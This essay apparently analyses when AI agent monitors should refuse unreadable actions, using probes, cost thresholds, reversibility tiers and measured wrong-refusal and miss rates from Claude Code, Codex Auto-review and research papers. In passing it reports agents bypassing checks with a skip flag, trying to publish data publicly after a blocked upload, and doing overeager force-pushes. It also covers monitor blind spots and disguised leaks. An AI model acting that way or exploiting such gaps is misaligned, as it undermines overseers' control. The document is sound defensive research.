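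Raghav's probe also flagged allowed disclosures, because it responded more to an upcoming disclosure than to whether that disclosure broke a rule. False alarms add up over a long task. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of replies and an agent makes 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the alarms are independent. Raghav found that halting an agent at any alarm would stop most harmless conversations.

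The same arithmetic applies to access requests. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests and 100 are unauthorised. A probe that flags 90% of the unauthorised requests and 10% of the authorised ones will flag 90 unauthorised requests and 990 authorised ones, so only one flag in 12 is correct. That is far too few for automatic refusal, but the probe reduces the number of requests that need a closer look from 10,000 to 1,080.

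Fayyazi and colleagues used the flags in roughly this way. The first time the probe flagged an action, their software adjusted the agent's activations and had it write that turn again. If the probe flagged a later action, the software asked an approver before running it. Each test started at a point where an agent had been about to break a rule. Without intervention, one model, Gemma-4, broke the rule in 70% of cases. With the probe and the approver, it did so in 9% and still completed all its authorised work. The approver was a program that applied the correct permission rule every time, which real reviewers won't do. The improvement persisted when another model acted as approver and passed unclear cases to a person, who had to look at a quarter of the requests.

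Some developers already use probes in practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewer model and an agent that investigates. A company that rents a model hosted on another company's servers usually can't use probes because it doesn't have access to the activations.

A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe ranked a violation above an acceptable action 94% of the time on familiar kinds of task, but only 81% of the time on kinds they had left out of the training. They conclude that the probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. If the agent has misread the ticket and believes the engineer is allowed to see the logs, the probe may well not flag the action, and the monitor will find the mistake only by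 checking the ticket.

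## When refusing costs less than allowing

Some actions stay unreadable after every attempt to decode, translate or rewrite them. If the encoded configuration is one of these, the monitor still has to decide whether to allow the deployment. The better choice depends on how likely the configuration is to be harmful, how much damage it could do, and how much would be lost by refusing a harmless deployment.

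### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the unread action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and B the cost of refusing a harmless one. Allowing the action costs L if it is harmful and nothing if it is harmless, so the average cost is pL. Refusing it costs B if it is harmless and nothing if it is harmful, so the average cost is (1 − p)B. Refusing is cheaper when

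pL > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L)

If both errors are equally bad, the monitor should refuse when harm is more likely than not. If allowing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the monitor should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1%, even if most of the actions it blocks are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that turns down a large card payment although it is probably legitimate.

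In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

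Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A developer would make this mistake by counting the ten minutes a deployment saves as a benefit of allowing it and again as a cost of refusing it. B is usually smaller than the value of the whole task, because the agent can often find another way to finish. L should include damage to other people as well as the developer's losses.

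### How much unreadability raises the probability

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that 20% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones have unreadable arguments. Out of a million actions, 20 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones are then unreadable, so p, the probability that an unreadable action is harmful, is about 0.2%.

If L is 1,000 times B, the threshold is about 0.1% and the monitor should refuse the unreadable actions. Refusing them all would lose 9,999 times B, compared with 20,000 times B for allowing them all, even though 499 of every 500 refusals would be wrong. If L is only 100 times B, the threshold is about 1% and the monitor should allow them, because the loss from the harmful ones would be only 2,000 times B.

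The same rule is easier to use when stated in odds. The monitor should refuse when the odds of harm among all actions, multiplied by the ratio of 20, exceed B/L. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio has to be above 10 to justify refusing when L is 1,000 times B, and above 100 when L is 100 times B. A developer who can't measure the ratio exactly may still be able to tell whether it is above 10.

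Decoding strings first can change whether refusing is right. If software decodes 95% of the harmless strings but only half of the harmful ones, about 500 harmless and 10 harmful strings remain undecoded, and p rises to about 2%. Refusing those strings is then right even if L is only 100 times B, and wrong refusals fall from 9,999 to about 500. These percentages are invented, but p will rise whenever the software decodes a larger share of the harmless strings than of the harmful ones.

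In this example, the other 80 harmful actions are readable, so a rule about unreadable ones does nothing to stop them.

### Paying for a closer look

The monitor can also have someone inspect the action. If the inspector is always right, this costs c whether or not the action is harmful. Inspecting then costs less than allowing when p is above c/L, and less than refusing when p is below 1 − c/B. The table gives the average cost in minutes when p is 0.2%, a wrong refusal wastes ten minutes and an inspection takes five.

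| Loss if a harmful action runs | Allow | Refuse | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 minutes (about four working weeks) | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 minutes (about two working days) | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Inspection costs the least in the first row, but not in the second, where the possible loss is too small to justify a five-minute inspection. An inspection that costs more than a wrong refusal is never worthwhile.

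Doctors face the same three choices when they decide whether to treat a patient, test first or do nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds and shows that testing is worthwhile only between them. These thresholds depend on how reliable the test is, just as the thresholds for inspecting an action depend on how reliable the inspector is. If the inspector misses a share m of harmful actions, the average time lost rises to c + pmL. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. At that miss rate, the average time lost in the first row would be about 22 minutes, which is worse than allowing the action without inspecting it.

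If the inspector missed 11% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's classifier did on the same commands, the loss would be about seven minutes. Inspection would still be the best choice, but only while p was below about 0.45%. Above that, the harm from the few actions the inspector missed would outweigh the work lost by refusing everything.

Inspection takes more than reading time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption, the time the person takes to answer and the delay to the task as separate burdens. If a release has to wait for the reviewer, the delay may be the largest of these. A read-only check by software avoids the interruption and needs only some computing power and a short wait. In trusted monitoring, scores from a weaker model that the developer trusts help direct scarce human review.

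These thresholds are closely related to a rule from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a program that may decline to classify an example. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes, where the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining. The program declines when the probability of a class is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it classifies an example only when one class is more than 80% likely. Setting B and L to 1 in the inspection thresholds gives the same range.

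Chow called declining to classify a case "rejection", but it means withholding a verdict, so it is closer to escalation than to refusal. For example, a program that sorts handwritten letters can pass an illegible one to a clerk. Under default refusal, an overseer treats an action that nobody can classify the same way as one known to be harmful, which is right only if refusing it is expected to do less harm than allowing it.

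### Where the probability comes from

Developers rarely know p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are known, and cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values.

Asking the monitor for an estimate may not help. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to withhold a verdict. An example may be ambiguous, because similar examples belong to both classes, or novel, because nothing in the training data resembles it. A string that nobody can decode is closer to novel. Many common classifiers learn the boundary between classes but not which inputs are unusual, so their estimates for such a string are unreliable.

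The developer can get a better estimate from past actions whose contents somebody later established, but needs many of them because harm is rare. If a random sample of 300 unreadable actions contains no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below 1%. Showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions, again with none harmful. The estimate holds only while agents and attackers behave as before. If they learned about the rule and the ratio fell from 20 to below 10, refusing would no longer be the better choice, even with L at 1,000 times B.

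A monitor with weak evidence can make the same decision every time. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models that review code patches. For each of 360 software issues, it used one patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed. The models estimated each patch's chance of failing, and another model scored it separately. Ordinary code combined the two into one estimate and accepted the patch if that estimate was below a threshold. When accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one counted as equally bad, the four combinations accepted between 58% and 68% of the 400 patches in the final test. When accepting a bad patch counted as ten times as bad, the threshold fell to about 9%, and every combination rejected all 400.

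Rejecting everything was reasonable here because, by design, half of the patches were bad. To accept a patch, a reviewer needed evidence strong enough to lower the chance of failure from 50% to below 9%, and these reviewers didn't have it. If only 5% of patches were bad, a reviewer with no useful evidence would accept everything under the same rule. For an action the monitor can't read, the developer's estimates of B, L and the rate of harm may determine the decision before the action arrives.

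The reviewer models did worse when Kudum and colleagues told them the costs and let them decide. If a wrong rejection costs 1, rejecting both patches costs 1 per issue, but the models' own decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7. Telling the models the costs also changed the probabilities they reported for the same patch by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points, although repeated runs of an unchanged prompt varied by nearly as much. For all four models, applying the high-cost threshold to estimates made under equal costs gave better results. A developer should therefore ask the monitor only for a probability and handle the costs and the threshold in ordinary code.

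### Choosing between misses and false alarms

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studies the unequal consequences of wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing actions by agents that test the security of clients' computer systems. An action outside the agreed scope can harm somebody who never consented to the test. Professional security testers labelled 4,897 actions, 7.7% of them out of scope, and eight models then judged the same actions.

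Caldwell and colleagues argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a miss lets the violation happen, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person. But too many false alarms can lead people to approve everything. The researchers therefore recommend two settings. In the first, GLM-5.2 was shown the user's request and the agent's earlier calls. It caught 87% of violations, and half of its flags were correct. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 was shown the request without the earlier calls. It caught 94% of violations, but only 39% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 19% of all actions.

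For every 1,000 actions, the Opus setting catches about five more violations and raises about 49 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. But Caldwell and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents to exceed their scope. If only one action in 10,000 were a violation and the models' error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 7,500 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify using the Opus setting. A developer who copied the recommended setting without measuring the rate of violations could easily choose the wrong one.

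The user's request was essential for these judgments. Given only a general policy, seven of the eight models missed nearly every violation, even though they could read the commands. Caldwell and colleagues didn't examine unreadable actions separately or test whether an agent could mislead the judge.

### Losses that a later action can't repair

A single value for L can hide large differences between harmful actions. If 99% of them cost 100 times B and 1% cost a million times B, the average is about 10,000 times B. A developer who had seen only typical cases would set L at 100 times B and allow the unread configuration. With the correct average, allowing it would cost about 20 times as much as refusing it. Even the correct average is inadequate if one loss could close the company, since savings on thousands of other actions wouldn't reopen it.

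A backup can reduce L, but only under certain conditions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) says exact restoration is possible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back already exists, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo a password leak once a stranger has seen the password.

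Undoing an action can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made another edit to represent a colleague's later work. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful program merged the versions when the edits were in different paragraphs and left the file alone when they overlapped. In a database test, deleting the agent's new table also deleted a row that somebody had since added. These were small, selected tests, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice, but they are a good reason to test the undo procedure before relying on it.

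### Stopping a job halfway

The threshold formula assumes that refusing a harmful action does no harm. This is wrong if the refusal interrupts a job that is unsafe to leave unfinished. For example, an agent may have moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when it issues a command the overseer cannot interpret. If a refusal stops the migration there, the website may fail for some customers.

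Let S be the damage caused by stopping, whether or not the next command is harmful. The monitor should then refuse only when

p > (B + S) / (B + L)

Suppose a wrong refusal wastes ten minutes of work and a harmful command wastes 10,000 minutes. If stopping the migration also causes 60 minutes of repairs, the threshold for refusing rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. At a p of 0.2%, letting the migration continue then loses less time on average than stopping it.

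It is better to reduce S in advance. The monitor can review the whole migration before the first step, when a refusal would still do little harm. The developer can also run the migration as a database transaction, so that the database undoes the changes if the job stops partway. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that extend this idea to agents. They prepare a compensating action for each step and run those actions in reverse order if something fails.

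A refusal can keep the user in a dangerous situation. The trading system in *AllPath* (2026) limits the value of trades but never applies those limits to closing an option position, because closing reduces risk and a user who can't close may keep losing money.

Evidence from other kinds of intervention also suggests that stopping an agent can do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that criticism from another model during a task consistently made results worse for agents that usually succeeded. For agents that often failed, it improved results by only about one to three percentage points.

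*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms, saving the state of each attempt at many points and trying different responses from the same state. When the response was to stop and start again, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately was worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. Beyond that, unnecessary restarts did more harm than the detector prevented. Failure did little harm in these tests, because a failed attempt only wasted time until it reached a limit. An agent that can leak a password can do much more harm, so more false alarms are justified when monitoring it.

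### Setting the rule by the worst the action could do

If the monitor can't read an action, it can't assess how serious or reversible the effects would be. The developer can still use the tool's permissions, the server it reaches and the limits of its sandbox to work out the worst the tool could do with any argument.

Waghmare and Sufi use this approach in a system that sorts tool calls into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. A tool starts in the class that fits its broadest effect. An argument can lower the class only if it matches a narrowly defined safe form, so an argument that the software can't recognise leaves the class unchanged. The system treats calls to unknown tools as irreversible.

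The table applies the threshold to four levels of possible damage, using the earlier p of 0.2%. The loss ratios are illustrative, and a developer would need to estimate their own.

| Worst plausible effect | L as a multiple of B | Refuse if p is above | Decision at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes files in a sandbox with no network access | 10 | 9% | Allow and log |
| Changes private data that has a tested backup | 100 | 1% | Allow and tell the user |
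| Changes shared settings that take people days to repair | 1,000 | 0.1% | Inspect, or refuse if nobody can |
| Sends data out, moves money or deletes data without a backup | 10,000 or more | 0.01% or lower | Refuse until a reliable reader has checked it |

The inspector has to be particularly reliable in the last row. If an inspection costs half as much as a wrong refusal, it is worthwhile in the third row as long as the inspector misses fewer than 25% of harmful actions, but in the last row only if the inspector misses fewer than 2.5%.

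This policy is similar to existing advice. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent act alone if the action has no effect, and notifying the user afterwards if the agent can restore the earlier state. They would require approval for most other actions and never let an agent take an irreversible one on its own. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of whether that oversight still works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies drafts as fully reversible, merged code as partly reversible and payments as irreversible. Judged by reversibility alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

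Choosing a category still requires judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the system's draft ratings with help from an AI model, 75 of the final ratings matched the drafts and 67 were higher. The right category can also depend on what the agent did earlier. A web request may be harmless at the start of a session but could leak private data once the agent has read some.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for agents that have read data. It treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. It would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that pauses only calls that change something. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine pauses to those of the simpler rule, but both rules would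 have paused more than a fifth of the calls in those runs.

Whether the monitor should allow the encoded configuration depends on where the agent wants to deploy it. On a throwaway server with no real passwords and no outside connections, the configuration could do little damage, so the monitor can allow it. On a server that holds customer data, it could expose that data to the internet, so the monitor should refuse it until someone has decoded and read it.

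## How much work default refusal loses

Refusing the encoded configuration loses work if the settings were harmless, because the deployment then happens late or not at all. A developer can prevent many such refusals by making agents use forms the monitor can read, but this may make agents worse at some tasks. Researchers have measured both kinds of loss, though rarely for unreadable actions.

### Wrong refusals in Claude Code

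The most detailed figures on blocked actions come from Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation of the Claude Code classifier. The classifier has a fast stage, which outputs a single yes-or-no token, and a reasoning stage, which reviews only the actions the fast stage flagged. The reasoning stage can allow a flagged action but can't block one that the fast stage let through, so adding it can only reduce wrong refusals and increase misses.

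The engineers used three datasets. Besides the 10,000 real tool calls, they collected 52 overeager actions that an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterwards. They also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, for example by putting a password in a web address, and disguised many of them.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
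|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These rates imply that, of the actions the fast stage had flagged, the reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless ones, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the leaks.

Default refusal would probably not have stopped most of the overeager actions that got through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The leaks are more relevant because a disguised leak may be unreadable. The two stages together missed 57 leaks, but the evaluation doesn't show how many were disguised.

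Claude Code now uses a newer model and more rules for this check. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement reports fewer misses on synthetic attacks but gives no new rate of wrong refusals, so the 0.4% figure may be out of date.

### Long sessions

Even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up when an agent works for hours. Over 500 checked calls, a monitor that wrongly refuses 8.5% of harmless actions will block about 42 of them. At 0.4% it will block about two, and the chance of at least one is

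1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 86.5%

This assumes that the errors are independent. They probably cluster, because an agent often repeats a kind of command that the monitor has misjudged. Fewer sessions would then contain a wrong refusal, but each of those would contain several.

Shorter tasks are less likely to run into a wrong refusal. In tests for *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that learns safety rules from coding agents' past misbehaviour, the unprotected agent made about 22 tool calls per task. If a monitor checked every call, the chance of at least one wrong refusal per task would be 86% at the 8.5% rate and 8% at the 0.4% rate. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, sees a denial in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions, and some of those denials are presumably correct.

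According to Anthropic, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after 20 blocks in a session, or three in a row. At 8.5%, wrong refusals alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 checked calls, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. With only the fast stage, users in long sessions would soon face the approval prompts that the classifier was supposed to replace.

### From blocked actions to unfinished tasks

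An agent can sometimes continue its work after a reviewer blocks an action. Anthropic says a wrong refusal usually makes Claude Code retry only once, because the agent reconsiders and finds another way. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Even if all seven denials were wrong, they would have interrupted the user only three times.

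An automatic monitor can also save work compared with having a person approve each action. Anthropic found that business customers who adopted the classifier completed about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so other differences between them and the rest may explain part of the gain.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured how refusals affect whole tasks, using a system that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents succeeded 72.7% of the time without the system, 70.9% when it gave feedback with its refusals, and 68.9% when it refused without feedback. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance. The effect of adding the system with feedback ranged from a gain of 4.4 percentage points for one small model to a loss of 6.5 points for a larger one. The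 system has a separate category for calls whose effect it can't determine, such as shell commands, but these success rates cover all refusals together.

Averages can hide the work lost to refusals. In the *AgentGuard* tests, the agent's average spending rose by only 2.5% and its tool calls by 4.1%. But reviewers who compared runs with and without the rules found that the rules had led the agent to lose some harmless work in 55 runs. In 29 of these, the rules had also prevented something unsafe. The main problem was that, after a rule stopped them, agents gave up on work they could still have done. An agent that gives up early makes fewer calls, so losing work can lower a run's cost.

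One wrong decision made before a task starts can also make it fail. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that predict which permissions an agent will need and withhold the rest. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%. If software enforced those decisions, the tasks would fail, because the agent can't get around a missing permission by rewriting a command.

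The same distinction applies to the encoded configuration. If the agent can resubmit the settings as plain text, then after a wrong refusal the agent only has to retry. But if a supplier has signed the configuration and only the encoded version will work, a wrong refusal stops the deployment until somebody decodes the configuration.

### A classifier that met unfamiliar formats

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports a much higher rate of wrong refusals. Fokou built an open-source agent whose actions go through fixed rules, then a pattern matcher and a small classifier, and finally a language model if the case is still unclear. He tested these checks by feeding them tool calls directly, as if an attacker had taken over the agent. The test used 280 attacks and 50 harmless actions, such as editing files, sending emails and building software.

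On the strictest setting, where the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 harmless actions. On the default setting, the language model instead of the classifier checked seven types of action, including writing files and sending emails. The system blocked no harmless actions on this setting but missed three attacks. If one action in 10,000 were an attack, the strictest setting would wrongly refuse more than 300,000 harmless actions for each extra attack it stopped.

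The classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong refusals. It had been trained on about 16,000 texts, some of which tried to manipulate a language model, but it had never seen an agent's tool calls. It labelled harmless emails, file edits and web requests as attacks with a confidence of 1.00, and it had no way to report that it couldn't interpret these formats. Sending the same actions to a more suitable reader removed the problem. The language model caused the other four wrong refusals, which Fokou notes might not recur in another run.

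With only 50 harmless actions, the results are imprecise. Eighteen refusals out of 50 are consistent with a true rate from 24% to 50%. Zero refusals are consistent with a rate as high as 6%, which would mean about 30 wrong refusals over 500 calls. The results on attacks probably overstate how well the system works, because Fokou added rules after early tests revealed gaps and then reported the results of the improved system.

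### Counting unreadable actions separately

Neither Fokou nor Anthropic counted how many of the blocked actions were unreadable, so their rates don't measure what default refusal would lose. The loss could be larger than either rate. Fokou's system checks a command that runs a script but not the script itself. Under default refusal, a monitor would have to block that command until the script had been read.

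Monitors also refuse many harmless actions for reasons unrelated to readability. *StepGuard* (2026), a report on a model that checks each step an agent takes, examined 307 of the model's wrong refusals. In 44% of them, the agent had made harmless use of a sensitive tool. In another 26%, the input had contained something suspicious, but the agent had handled it safely. The model was too strict in these cases, and decoding the actions wouldn't have helped. Default refusal would therefore add to a monitor's existing wrong refusals.

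That addition depends on how many harmless actions remain unreadable after software decoding. If 1% of harmless actions have unreadable arguments, as in the earlier example, default refusal would block about five of 500 checked calls, on top of the two that a monitor with a 0.4% error rate would block anyway. If software first decodes 95% of the unreadable arguments, the expected number of these extra refusals falls to 0.25, and the chance of at least one in the session is about 22%.

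Before enforcing the rule, a developer can measure how much harmless work it would block. For a week, the monitor could log every action it would have refused as unreadable, but use only its other checks to allow or refuse the action. Someone would then have to examine a sample of those actions, because the log alone doesn't show which were harmless.

### What readable reasoning costs

If agents have to write in a form the monitor can read, the monitor will refuse fewer of their actions. Most of the evidence on the downsides of this requirement concerns the chain of thought rather than actions.

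Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that often switches between Chinese and English as it reasons. It mixed the languages in 77% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. When they prevented it from writing English words but still allowed mathematical notation, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Mixing may help because some ideas are easier to express in one language than in the other. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while the usual Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

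But restricting the model to one language doesn't always reduce accuracy. On problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues also warn that blocking words may disrupt a model, so part of the 5.6-point loss may come from the method. When the mathematics problems were in English, the model mixed languages in only 0.6% of its answers, so a developer whose monitor reads English would have had almost nothing to forbid.

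The restriction may even help users of other languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing is most common when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, and that restricting the reasoning to the Latin or Chinese script improved performance by up to 110%. If a user writes in Amharic, having the agent reason in English might improve its work and make its reasoning easier for the monitor to read.

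A developer can also encourage a model to reason in a single language during training instead of blocking words afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward based on the share of words in the chain of thought in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered coding results.

The full R1 model shows that a loss can also be temporary. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from the same base model. R1-Zero, which learned without example solutions, scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition. R1 scored 59.0% after its first stage of training, which used a small set of readable examples. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of that set. After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8%, but Li and colleagues found that it still switched languages in 27% of its answers to Chinese problems.

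Readable reasoning can also take more tokens, and therefore more time and money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. They scored its reasoning on Google DeepMind's legibility and coverage scales, combined into one number from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 as the reasoning became shorter.

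They then trained the model to write reasoning that reveals more about its answer. For each question, the software samples several chains of thought. It compares the answer's probability after the reasoning that led to it with that answer's average probability after all the samples. If the two are equal, the reasoning reveals little about the answer and earns no reward. This training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on the competition problems and on a broad exam.

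*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found no fixed relationship between ability and readable reasoning. In one small model, reasoning became easier to monitor as coding ability improved but harder as mathematical ability improved. Training another small model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance.

Some of the loss may come from asking one model both to solve problems correctly and to write solutions that another model can check. A model trained to do both in a prover-verifier game can become less accurate, a loss that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the legibility tax. To avoid it, the researchers left the problem-solving model unchanged and trained a second model to translate its finished solutions into a checkable form. The solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy,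 though the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

### Which of these costs apply to actions

Restricting the chain of thought can lower accuracy because the model uses that text to work out its answer. But the agent has already chosen the memory limits and addresses by the time it submits the configuration, so writing them in plain text instead of base64 shouldn't change them. Plain text is also shorter, at about 1,500 characters instead of 2,000.

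The results on mixed languages don't apply to most actions either, because an agent can issue the same delete command whatever language it reasons in.

Separate translation is easier to apply. When the deployment software encodes the agent's plain settings, the translation is exact and the agent needs no new training.

Accuracy could still suffer if the agent works out its solution while writing the action. When an agent writes a long program, for example, the program is both its action and part of its reasoning. Allowing only short, simple commands might exclude the best solution or force the agent to keep track of many intermediate results. None of these studies measured that loss.

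The work lost to extra steps is more predictable. Suppose an agent would normally write one program that makes 30 tool calls, but the developer requires 30 separate calls so that the monitor can read each one. If the monitor wrongly refuses 0.4% of the time per check, the chance of at least one wrong refusal rises from 0.4% to about 11%. The monitor might make fewer mistakes on short calls than on a long program, so the developer would need to test both versions on the same tasks.

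## What should happen after a refusal

A wrong refusal of the encoded configuration may waste a minute or half a working day, depending on what the software does next. It can return the refusal to the agent, ask a person to decide, or end the session. The table applies the earlier break-even formula to each option, assuming that a harmful configuration would do 10,000 minutes of damage. The times are illustrative.

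| After the refusal | Time lost if the action was harmless | Refuse if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resubmits the settings in plain text | 1 minute | 0.01% |
| The agent waits for a person | 30 minutes | 0.3% |
| The session ends and somebody restarts the task | 4 hours | 2.3% |

The developer has to decide what happens after a refusal before deciding when the monitor should refuse. If 0.2% of unreadable actions are harmful, as in the earlier example, the monitor should refuse when the agent can simply resubmit, but allow the action when every refusal means a half-hour wait or a lost session.

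### Ending the session

Ending the session at the first refusal wastes the most work in long jobs. If a monitor wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, a session that needs 500 checked calls would get through about 216 of them on average before ending. For this reason, Anthropic built Claude Code to continue after a refusal.

Claude Code originally stopped unattended runs, such as overnight jobs, once refusals reached a limit. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it now blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working, which saves the rest of the job. However, these runs no longer have the limit, which Anthropic's engineers had introduced as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to get the same result. A developer could instead pause the job at the limit, save its state and leave the refused action for somebody to examine later.

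### Returning the refusal to the agent

Claude Code and Codex both return refusals to the agent. Codex includes the reviewer's reasons, but according to Anthropic, the agent in most Claude Code sessions now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

A fixed refusal message is a poor response to an unreadable action because the agent can't tell what to change. It should choose a different setting if the classifier found a dangerous one, but send the same settings in plain text if the classifier couldn't read the configuration. A fixed message does give a hijacked agent less help in working out what the monitor would accept. The developer can keep most of that protection by fully explaining problems with an action's form and only briefly explaining judgments about its content. For example, telling the agent that the third argument did not decode to a settings file gives it no information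 about which settings the monitor would reject.

The agent may also respond by trying something worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are built to look for another path after a denial. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt and referred the decision to the user. In another incident, an agent retried a deployment that had failed a preliminary check, using a flag that skipped the check. An agent that can't get the encoded configuration approved might log in to the server and change the settings by hand. The monitor could read those commands easily, but they might be riskier than the deployment it refused.

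### How well Auto-review works

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that with Auto-review, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve these requests themselves.

To see how often the reviewer gets in the way, they ran it on requests that OpenAI employees had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% include both wrong refusals and actions that the employees should have stopped. The safety tests used mostly synthetic cases:

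| Test | Caught by the reviewer |
|---|---|
| An agent oversteps what its user wanted | 90.3% |
| Hostile text tries to make the agent run code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same test with deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 96.1% |

The reviewer passed a benchmark case if it would have rejected at least one action in the run, which is easier than stopping the harmful action itself. Trębacz and colleagues think most of the misses in the third row were too minor to block. They also warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

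An outside test gave a less favourable result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each, all containing hostile text meant to take over the agent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when Auto-review was on. None succeeded against three Claude models with Claude Code's monitor on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test shows that Auto-review helps, but it is weak evidence about which company has the better monitor. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

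### When the monitor can't interpret the action

Claude Code has specific rules for some unreadable actions, such as the forced deletes described earlier. Another rule applies in the mode that approves simple file edits automatically. If a PowerShell argument contains a quotation mark, its meaning may depend on whether the shell treats the mark as part of the text, so Claude Code asks the user. The agent can avoid the prompt by passing the text through a named parameter, which removes the ambiguity.

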